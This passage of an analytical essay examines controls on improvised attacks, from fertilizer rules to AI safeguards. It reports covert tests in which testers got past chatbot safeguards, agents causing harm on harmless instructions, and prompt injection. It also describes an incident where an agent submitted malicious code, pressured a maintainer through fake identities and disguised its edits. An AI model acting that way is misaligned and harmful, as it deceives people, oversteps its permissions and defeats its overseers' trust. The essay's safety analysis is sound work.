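| 2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities | The center set no such signs, for example suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets |
| 3. Where feasible, collect intelligence on those signs | Nobody told the agencies to look for them |
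| 4. Adopt defences that deflect the worst possibilities, or at least give earlier warning | Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts analysed the defences on board or against an aircraft under terrorist control |

The third step would have mattered most in the summer of 2001. In July an FBI agent in Arizona reported that possible extremists were taking aviation training. In August authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and CIA leaders received a briefing on the arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the warning system because nobody had decided in advance that such news was significant.

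The Commission wrote that the older methods in general "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The one exception was al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the Commission found that analysts had regularly applied the methods. Chemical and biological weapons also lead today's AI developers' lists of dangerous domains.

The Commission believed that a proper analysis would soon have shown that the attackers' main difficulty was finding people who could fly a large jet and were willing to die. Al-Qaeda had never had such people before. If that is right, an improvised attack made of ordinary things can still depend on one unusual step, and watching for that step is far less burdensome than restricting the ordinary things. Flight training alone is too common to be a useful sign, since nearly all student pilots are harmless. The Commission proposed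 looking for flight training combined with existing grounds for suspicion. The same four steps could guide the testing of AI models.

The steps alone would not have corrected the FAA's mistake. The second step concerns the most dangerous possibilities, so somebody still has to rank them, and the FAA had ranked this one low because of its assumptions about the hijackers' aims. The Commission suggests that CIA analysts could have helped explain what sort of dialogue al-Qaeda wanted, but the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijackings. People outside the group that makes a ranking need to be able to challenge the assumptions behind it.

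The Commission tried to guard against hindsight. It quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is always clear after the event, when everyone knows which disaster it pointed to. The commissioners asked whether insights that now seemed obvious would have meant much at the time. Some of their conclusions are still open to this objection. The claim that analysis would "soon" have found the plot's weak point is easier to make now that the plot is known. Analysts in 1999 would have been working on many other plots as well, most of which never happened.

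### The Oklahoma City bombing and the rule that never came

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, an American antigovernment extremist, destroyed much of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb. He and his accomplice, Terry Nichols, had made the bomb mainly from ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer also used in mining and first-aid products.

A month before the Oklahoma City bombing, a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people. In June, President Clinton issued a directive on terrorism and, alarmed by the Tokyo attack, gave the highest priority to attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to the 9/11 Commission. The fertilizer bomb in Oklahoma City had killed 14 times as many people as the nerve gas. The priority is defensible, because the listed weapons could have killed far more people than either attack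 did, but it shows how readily officials focus on the kind of weapon. Clinton also responded to the Oklahoma City bombing with proposals that included traceable additives in explosives and more money for the police.

Congress did not order a rule on the fertilizer itself until December 2007, more than 12 years after the bombing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* describes the rule the government proposed in 2011. Buyers and sellers would have to register, and officials would check them against a terrorist watchlist. Sellers would check a buyer's registration and identity, keep records and report thefts. This is a mild restriction on an ordinary product, since farmers could keep buying it after one check.

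The rule has never taken effect. The government asked for public comments in 2008, before drafting it, and published a technical study in 2019, according to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*. In February 2024 the Federal Register still listed the rule at the proposal stage. By September 2025 the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed it under "Long-Term Actions", nearly 18 years after Congress asked for it.

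A broader US program ended in July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire. From 2007 it had required high-risk chemical facilities to meet 18 security standards, and CISA inspected them. In 2023 CISA classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk, mainly because of the dangerous chemicals they held. *Chemical Security*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in September 2026, reports that the lapse ended the inspections and the checking of about 500,000 people against the terrorist watchlist. Owners now decide how much security they need. GAO recommended a voluntary way to check staff, but CISA did not agree. CISA had not assessed how the lapse had affected security.

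These delays make the value of the controls harder to judge. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) noted that the US had not had a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s, but the fertilizer rule was not in force during that time. Police work, voluntary industry programs and the facility standards may have helped, or few people may have wanted to copy McVeigh.

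### From one substance to a longer list

The committee was also sceptical of the proposed rule because it concluded that controlling a single substance cannot adequately reduce the threat when alternatives exist and terrorists have switched to them before. Its example was Northern Ireland, where the authorities controlled individual chemicals in response to particular attacks, but the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and did as much damage as before.

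The committee responded with a longer list of 28 substances, sorted into three groups by priority. One of its three criteria was whether bombers had used the substance before. That criterion would have kept one product out of the top group, but the committee included it because it expected the product to become a significant threat. The exception was sensible, but the committee had to use expert judgement to correct the list's criteria before the list was published. It also advised the government to review the priorities regularly and not treat any group as fixed.

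It then compared four ways to control sales to the public: a ban, a licence, a register of buyers, and existing controls with more training and reporting. No option was clearly best. Stricter controls would better keep substances from attackers, but would also prevent more legitimate sales and give attackers a stronger reason to switch. The committee wanted a fuller analysis of costs and benefits before the government chose.

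A 2013 EU regulation restricted sales of certain substances to the public, and member states used bans, licences and registers. The committee reported preliminary evidence that these controls had reduced the amount on the market and made suspicious incidents easier to investigate, at some cost to industry and users. The reduction is encouraging, but it measures access to the substances and does not show that there were fewer attacks.

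Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 replaced the earlier law and has applied since 1 February 2021. It lists substances that the public may not buy, though member states can license some of them. A second list covers substances that remain on sale but that sellers must monitor. For substances on either list, sellers and online marketplaces must report a transaction to the national authorities within 24 hours if there are reasonable grounds to think that the buyer means to make explosives illegally.

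The reporting duty adds a test of purpose to a list of substances, an approach that arms-control treaties also use. Shops can serve gardeners and report the rare customer who gives real cause for concern, so the second list can include products too useful to ban. But the duty applies only to listed products. Someone who sells an unlisted substance or rents out a truck has no duty under the regulation, however strange the customer seems. A member state can restrict a further substance if it has good reason to believe that people could make explosives from it, which helps with new ingredients but not with other means of attack.

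### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijackings

The best-known measurement of displacement involves the checkpoints that let the short knives through. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993), counts international terrorist incidents of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. It examines how the counts changed after six policies, including the introduction of metal detectors in US airports in January 1973.

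A simple comparison of hijackings before and after 1973 would miss any attacks that replaced them. Enders and Sandler therefore used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that estimates several series together. In its general form:

y(t) = c + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₚy(t−p) + Bz(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the set of counts for quarter t, one for each type of attack, such as hijackings or assassinations. The A terms capture how each count depends on earlier counts of every type, since a run of hijackings may be followed by more hijackings or by fewer kidnappings. z(t) represents the policies, and for a permanent measure it is 0 before the measure begins and 1 afterwards. B estimates how much each type of attack rose or fell when the policy started, and the A terms carry that change into later quarters. If B were negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, that would suggest displacement.

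Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Stronger protection for US embassies led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run. They concluded that a policy's unintended effects could outweigh its intended ones.

The causes are uncertain. Metal detectors were introduced only once, so the model compares two periods that also differed in other ways. The US and Cuba signed an agreement on returning or prosecuting hijackers in February 1973, the same quarter the detectors arrived, and quarterly data can't separate the two effects. Other hostage-taking might also have grown in the 1970s for political reasons, even without the detectors. The embassy results make the finding more persuasive because they point the same way, although they have rival explanations too.

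The counts also leave out how much harm each attack did. Suppose a control prevents attacks that would each have caused harm h, and each prevented attack leads on average to s replacement attacks that each cause harm r. The control reduces total harm only if s × r is less than h. For example, if a control prevents ten attacks that would have killed 20 people each, and half of the attackers switch to attacks that kill five people each, it prevents 200 deaths and leads to 25. If the ten attacks would have killed only one person each, the same control prevents ten deaths and leads to 25. The number of attacks falls by half in both cases. Most hijackings before 2001 killed few people or none, while assassins set out to kill, so the second case could plausibly apply to metal detectors.

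### The turn to vehicles

In July 2016 a man drove a rented truck through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Other attackers used vehicles in Berlin later that year and in London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York in 2017. On New Year's Day 2025 a driver killed 14 people in New Orleans. Of these attacks, only the one in Nice had a death toll above the threshold of 50 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

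The National Academies wrote that even if a government made bombs impossible to build, terrorists could turn to other lethal means, such as the knives, guns and vehicles that had recently been used in attacks. Vehicle attacks in Europe became frequent after the EU's first restrictions on explosive ingredients came into force in 2014, which may reflect such a shift.

Even so, it is hard to show that the restrictions caused the change. Terrorist propaganda had urged followers to use vehicles for years, and each widely reported attack gave others an example. Many of the attackers acted alone and may never have considered a bomb. If so, they started with ordinary means, and controls on explosives could not have displaced them. Bombings also continued, with suicide attacks in Brussels in March 2016 and Manchester in May 2017, between or shortly before the vehicle attacks. Both explanations support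 premise 4, but only displacement would count against the controls on explosives.

### Whether controls reduce harm or move it

Complete displacement would make controls pointless, but most evidence from ordinary crime is against it. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks or street lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or forms that the measure did not target. When crime did move to nearby places, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction.

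Many burglars act on an opportunity and give up when it disappears, while a committed terrorist group can spend years looking for another. Research on hijacking fits this distinction. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero, 2005) examined attempts around the world from 1931 to 2003. Measures such as metal detectors made new attempts less likely, but when the study analyzed terrorist and non-terrorist hijackers separately, the effect was statistically significant only for the non-terrorists, who included people who wanted a ransom or a free flight to Cuba.

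Some of the men al-Qaeda had chosen for the September 2001 attacks could not get into the US, and the 9/11 Commission notes that the organisation adapted. The Commission doubted that watchlists alone would have prevented the attacks, even if they had kept out two of the eventual hijackers, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda could presumably have replaced them.

A list therefore probably prevents more harm by impulsive or poorly resourced people than by organised groups, and someone who acts alone will often lack the money and skill to switch. How much harm remains depends on what the attackers who do switch can do next. The National Academies committee asked for research on how difficult a substance must be to obtain before a terrorist turns to something else, and on whether the new tactic raises or lowers the overall risk.

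## What is known about AI and improvised attacks

Someone who cannot get a restricted weapon can now ask an AI model what else would work. Public evidence about such help is recent and mostly concerns enforcement failures, such as chatbots giving information about bombs despite their safeguards. There is much less evidence of coverage failures. Researchers have better data on agents that improvise harmful actions while working for a user who intends no harm.

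### Plots that involved chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has collected cases in which would-be attackers used chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) reports that ICCT has identified "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, but it analyses twelve violent plots. The twelfth may be a late addition, or a case from outside that period or region. The true number is probably higher than either, since people outside an investigation don't know what a suspect typed until the police or a court reveals it.

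ICCT chose cases in which AI may have helped to prepare an attack and left out the many extremists who use it only for propaganda, which is sensible for a study of what AI adds to attackers' abilities. But because all the plots it collected used AI, they cannot show whether AI made them more likely or more dangerous without a comparison with similar plots that did not use it.

Even the role AI played can be unclear. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning. They have not released details, so outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot supplied technical instructions or only helped with a schedule. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI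 to plan mass shootings, but "plan" could again mean a lot of help or very little.

The count also has to be compared with a baseline, because so many people use chatbots for all sorts of tasks. Suppose 40% of people who plot attacks would ask a chatbot the questions they once typed into a search engine. Investigators would then expect to find some operational use of AI in 12 of 30 plots, even if the AI made no difference to any of them.

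Investigators are also more likely to notice a question about explosives in a suspect's chat history than one about van hire, which looks ordinary. Police and court records therefore probably overrepresent enforcement failures relative to coverage failures, though nobody can say by how much.

The closest thing to a documented coverage failure comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes how the jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. *The Handler Was the App*, by dexteringram, reports that Juelich's research at Cambridge rests on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). Some of the AI help concerned explosives, which is an enforcement failure. But ISWAP also used AI to learn a way of riding ordinary motorcycles that it needed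 for an assault. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

No dangerous-domain list includes motorcycles. If the fighters asked only about riding, this was a coverage failure, because no category described their request. If they mentioned the assault, the request fell under a guard model's category for violent crimes and the safeguard failed to catch it. The deaths also suggest that the advice did little to make up for a lack of skill.

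Interviews can uncover uses of AI that never reach a court, but former fighters may misremember, overstate or play down what they did. Interviews also cannot establish what Boko Haram would have managed without AI. Juelich writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", though some former members said Boko Haram had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties.

### Usable plans from four chatbots

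The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) avoided the problem of hidden chat histories by having investigators play the attacker. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After discussions with experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each.

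Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but investigators got past them with commonly known techniques.

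The bomb results are mainly an enforcement failure, and a longer list would not have changed them. The three frontier policies reserve their main lists for larger catastrophes and do not name conventional bombs, but the platforms' everyday safeguards clearly cover such bombs, since the prompts triggered those safeguards.

The grid scenario is harder to classify. It relied on drones and firearms, which people in the US can buy lawfully, so a list of restricted goods would have missed at least the drones. But the conversations were about an attack, and the safeguards responded to that too, so as a request for information, the scenario was another enforcement failure. If the same person had asked an agent to order a drone without mentioning the grid, the request would have looked like any other purchase. GAO tested what the platforms would tell a user, so its results do not show how an agent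 would handle that order.

The investigators ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News, and the published results do not reveal which company's product did what. Four successes in four attempts are weak evidence about the usual success rate. A 47% chance of success on every platform, which would still be alarming, would produce four successes about one time in twenty. The 12-hour figure is also an uncertain guide to real attackers, since GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Unlike real attackers, the investigators did not have to worry that a suspended account might lead the police to them.

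Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO in broadly similar replies that they continually test their systems, expand their safeguards and use several layers of protection to catch wrongdoing. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the test in the spring. This is plausible, because each has released new models since then, but only repeating the test could show how much the changes helped. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, told reporters that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk.

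A larger test had a lower success rate. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, as DW reported in July 2026. ICCT describes this as a third of the models giving helpful answers, which is a different claim. By October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* had reported that three in five models failed the watchdog's safety test. A count of models depends on where the tester sets the pass mark, so the rate per request is easier to interpret.

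A 32% rate per request is compatible with four successes out of four, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 32% chance, someone who tried ten times would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.68¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success.

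All of these tests used chatbots. Agents may be easier to misuse. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (2026) tested three models on 1,040 matched pairs of prompts and found that they refused harmful requests 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points less often when the requests were phrased as tool operations.

### Agents that cause harm on harmless instructions

An agent can also do damage that its user never wanted. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for such cases among everyday computer tasks. A language model proposed a harm that might plausibly occur during each task, then slightly reworded the instruction to make that harm more likely. The wording had to stay realistic and innocent. A program called AutoElicit then ran the agent, checked what it had done and adjusted the wording again.

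In one task, the user wanted a computer account with limited rights. The agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which weakened security for everyone on it. AutoElicit started from 361 reworded instructions and found that Claude 4.5 Haiku caused harm in up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. People confirmed 117 successful rewordings, which also led other companies' agents to cause harm.

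These percentages show that innocent wordings with bad outcomes are easy to find, not how often users write them. AutoElicit started with tasks where a harm seemed plausible and kept searching for a wording that produced it. Jones and colleagues excluded simple blunders, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", and counted only cases where the agent worked deliberately towards the harmful result. They judged this from the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge is an imperfect guide.

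*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 handwritten tasks, all with harmless instructions. In 159 of the tasks, the danger is already on the screen, for example a website that steals passwords. In the other 141, the agent causes harm by doing what it was asked, for example by forwarding to an outsider a document that contains confidential passwords. An agent fails a task if it does something harmful in at least one of three runs. Visiting a dangerous website counts only if the agent then does something like enter personal details.

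| Agent | Danger already on the screen | Harm from doing the job | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, directed by GPT-5 in a multi-agent system | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B, an open-source agent | 96.2% | 91.5% | 94.0% |

The middle column of results is the most relevant to improvised harm. In many of the tasks where the danger appears on the screen, someone other than the user has set a malicious trap.

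Counting the worst of three runs raises the figures. If the runs are independent, an agent that fails 73% of tasks on this measure fails between 35% and 73% of the time on a single run. The rate is 35% if every task carries the same risk, because 1 − (1 − 0.35)³ is about 0.73, and 73% if the agent always fails some tasks and never fails the rest. Even 35% is far too high for an agent with access to someone's email.

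When Ding and colleagues also rewrote their harmless instructions as openly malicious ones, the agents did considerably less harm. Their safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely later. The models could recognise danger when the user stated it, but often missed it when it emerged only during the task, which is also why the truck booking gets through.

Both studies tested Claude models from 2025, and newer models may do better. A longer list of forbidden subjects or better judgement of the user's purpose would not have helped much in these tasks, because the subjects were routine and the users were innocent.

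### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an agent did something similar outside a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, looked for help outside the network. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

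A human maintainer refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases people's vigilance had prevented it rather than any technical barrier.

The exercise comprised 122 runs with seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
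|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The nine runs were not independent, so we can't conclude that Mythos 5 does this in one run out of five. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It left accounts and messages online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

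The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the company's generally released models have those safeguards switched on. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But UK AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

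The agent improvised without a malicious user. The institute had granted internet access so that agents could download tools, and the agent found that it could also use this access to deceive people. Nobody had told it not to, because the institute had thought models with safety training didn't need such instructions. Hacking is on the developers' lists, so this was not purely a coverage failure. It was not an ordinary enforcement failure either, because the institute had turned the enforcement off.

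One explanation is that the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident from just before the agent submitted the code. Long-running agents work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue, with another program simulating the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful.

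After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Even after all 16 additions, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also wrote into the summary that it must not attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people.

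This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely to be the whole explanation. However, models in the replays may realise that they are in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison for that reason. Suspicion can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing it.

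The models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. A further evaluation of eight models in 100 invented scenarios found unsanctioned attacks by other models too, so the behaviour is not limited to one model or one exercise.

### How often this happens

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains the largest published search for agents that attack outsiders on their own initiative. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and later a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an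 automated first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The incident rate depends greatly on which transcripts one counts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure is reassuring only if the agents in those transcripts had a realistic chance to do harm, and many had no internet access. The search covered tests, training and other internal records rather than customers' conversations, so neither figure measures how often agents used by the public cause such harm.

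Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of how often AI models give people who are planning attacks help that falls outside the listed domains. Sampling conversations at random would be an impractical way to get one. If one conversation in a million involved such help, researchers would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and they would still have to recognise it.

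Working backwards from known attackers would be more promising. After an arrest, investigators could examine everything the suspect had asked an AI model, including ordinary questions about opening hours and van hire, and note which questions the safeguards had flagged. Courts and companies already hold some of these records. This method would miss attackers who left no trace, but it would show whether those who were caught had often received help on topics outside the lists.

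### Whether a search engine would have done as well

Much of what a chatbot tells an attacker is already on the internet. What matters for policy is the uplift, meaning the difference AI makes:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

OpenAI's "net new" criterion makes a similar comparison, with the tools of about 2021 as the baseline. The plots and the GAO test are mostly evidence of what people can do with AI. Investigators in the test got a usable plan in less than 12 hours with a chatbot, but the test was not designed to measure how long they would have needed with a search engine. The chatbots added almost nothing if the search would have taken 13 hours, but if it would have taken 200, many would-be attackers might give up without AI.

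Some researchers think AI has helped attackers only modestly so far. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves what terrorists can do in practice. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to gradually lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning. An essay from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns against assuming that each new tactic a technology allows will transform terrorism.

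The sceptics are probably right that chatbots add little to the simplest improvised attacks, such as driving a truck into a crowd, which takes no expertise. AI is likely to make more difference to attacks that use ordinary goods but need planning or technical knowledge, as the grid scenario did. It could also help people who lack the patience to search dozens of websites and work out which are wrong.

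The comparison with a search engine works less well for agents, because a search engine cannot create accounts, write to a maintainer under several names or continue for days. Previously, a person had to do those things alone or find accomplices, who take time to recruit and may go to the police. In the AISI incident, the agent did all of this without a malicious user, and the attempt failed. The incident suggests that researchers should measure agents against a human accomplice as well as a search engine, though it does not establish how much an agent would help someone who meant harm.

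## When harmless tools combine into a harmful one

Operators usually decide what an agent may do one tool at a time. An office might give its agent one tool that reads private files, so that it can answer questions about contracts, and another that sends messages to outsiders, so that it can arrange meetings. A reviewer who looked at either tool alone would correctly conclude that it couldn't leak a contract, because the file reader can't send anything and the messaging tool can't read files. But an agent with both tools can read a contract and send it to a stranger.

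In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends out the summary, passing every check on the individual tools. Stricter vetting of each tool would not help. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a rule that rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and communicates with the outside. The rule admits a database reader, which only reads the data, and a project-management client, which only communicates with the outside.

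The leak doesn't need a malicious user either. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) adds a third ingredient, text that an outsider controls, such as a web page or an incoming email. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read, so the outsider can put a request for the private data in that text. Willison notes that companies have fixed many such leaks in their own products but cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources. Each company sees only its own tool, and nobody has reviewed the combination.

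### Capability closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a formal model of the problem. It has four parts:

- **Capabilities** are points, each standing for something an agent can do or bring about.
- **Composition rules** lead from one set of capabilities to another. A rule fires only when all its inputs are present, and it then adds its outputs.
- **The closure** of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules as often as possible.
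- **Forbidden capabilities** are the outcomes to prevent. A starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

Computing a closure begins with the starting set of capabilities. Each round finds every rule whose inputs are all in the set and adds the outputs, and the rounds continue until one adds nothing new. The procedure must end because the number of capabilities is finite and the model never removes one.

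The office agent needs four capabilities:

- r: read private files
- m: send messages to outsiders
- s: produce a summary of a private file
- f: deliver private information to an outsider (forbidden)

Two rules connect them:

1. {r} → {s}
2. {s, m} → {f}

| Starting set | After round 1 | After round 2 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r} | {r, s} | {r, s} | Yes |
| {m} | {m} | {m} | Yes |
| {r, m} | {r, m, s} | {r, m, s, f} | No |

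With r alone, the first rule fires and adds s, the summary, but the second rule can't fire without m. With m alone, neither rule fires. With both r and m, the first rule produces the summary and the second sends it out.

The table also proves Spera's main theorem, that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, because {r} and {m} are both safe but {r, m} is not. Spera's own proof is even shorter and uses three capabilities and a single rule that requires two of them to produce the third.

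The theorem depends on rules with more than one input. If every rule had a single input, one could trace any forbidden capability back, rule by rule, to a single capability in one of the two original sets. That set would have been unsafe by itself, so approving each tool separately would work.

The combined tools can also belong to different agents that share what they have. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group of agents may have dangerous capabilities that no member has. Testing one agent at a time would miss these capabilities. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to pass one another ways into the system, and Anderson thinks they might have failed without it.

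Spera acknowledges that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians had worked out the behaviour of such rules by 1976, and security engineers have known for decades that people can combine minor privileges into major ones. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows that computing a closure is the same as running a program in the simplest form of Datalog, an established database query language. He presents his contribution as applying this to AI agents and working out the consequences. He has a commercial interest, since he works for an AI company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods. Anyone can check the proof in a minute, but his commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the broader claims.

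### What a computer can check quickly

A closure is quick to compute. The number of steps grows in proportion to n + m × k, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of inputs to any rule. An agent with 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five inputs would need roughly 51,000 steps, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

Spera also proves that it is P-complete to detect capabilities that appear only because of rules with several inputs. This means one computer can detect them quickly, but splitting the work among many processors probably would not speed it up much. He takes this as a formal explanation of why separate audits of components fall short. This overstates the result, because it concerns computing time, and the counterexample already shows that separate audits can fail.

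An operator might prefer to work out all the dangerous combinations in advance. A set of permissions is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member would make it safe. The office example has three such sets: {r, m}, {s, m} and {f}. The operator could then approve or reject a new agent just by checking whether its permissions include any of these sets.

Spera claims that even deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would almost certainly rule out a fast method. The claim is wrong, and the follow-up repeats it. Testing a set of five capabilities takes only six fast calculations, one for the closure of the whole set and one for the closure of each subset that leaves out a single member. The real difficulty is that the full list can be enormous. If a forbidden outcome needs 20 ingredients and either of two tools can supply each one, there are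 2²⁰ ways to choose the tools, so the list has more than a million entries.

The paper's own example contradicts another of its claims. Spera states that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning a new one adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. But in the example, giving m to an agent with no capabilities adds only m, while giving it to an agent that has r adds both m and f. Neither error affects the main theorem, but the second shows that nobody can give a permission a fixed risk score without knowing what else the agent can do.

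### How often tools combine dangerously

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a joint dependency, meaning a step that needed several inputs at once. The share was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. A program inferred the dependencies in the first, and two people checked a tenth of its records and mostly agreed. The second came with its own labels. Spera has planned a replication on two more datasets but has not reported results. Confusingly, the follow-up attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment.

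Even if the 42.6% figure is right, it shows only that rules with several inputs are common enough for the theorem to matter in practice, not how many of them lead to harm. Some are harmless, as in Spera's travel agent example, where finding the best price for a trip depends jointly on the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

For *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. The researchers scanned each one for eight capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and for ten forbidden combinations of them. The scan found no forbidden combination in 651 of the skills, so these passed individually. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, 22.25% contained a forbidden combination.

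Most of those alarms were false. The scanner matched words and code patterns, so a mention of the network in a skill's documentation could count as network access. Wang and colleagues audited 200 of the matches and estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 27.4%. If the same share applies to pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky even though both skills passed. The estimate depends on one human auditor, who saw two AI models' verdicts before deciding. For the most common combination, file reading with network access, only 2 of the 20 audited matches were real risks.

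A dangerous pair also does nothing until an agent uses it. Wang and colleagues put the same openly dangerous request to six models and changed only the skills described to them. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a flagged pair and in 17 of 18 with no skills at all. The models had no working tools and the trials recorded only what they wrote, so the results measure willingness, not ability. Adding the pair evidently did not make these models more willing. The closure gives the outer limit of what an agent could do, but what it does within that limit depends heavily on the model and the request.

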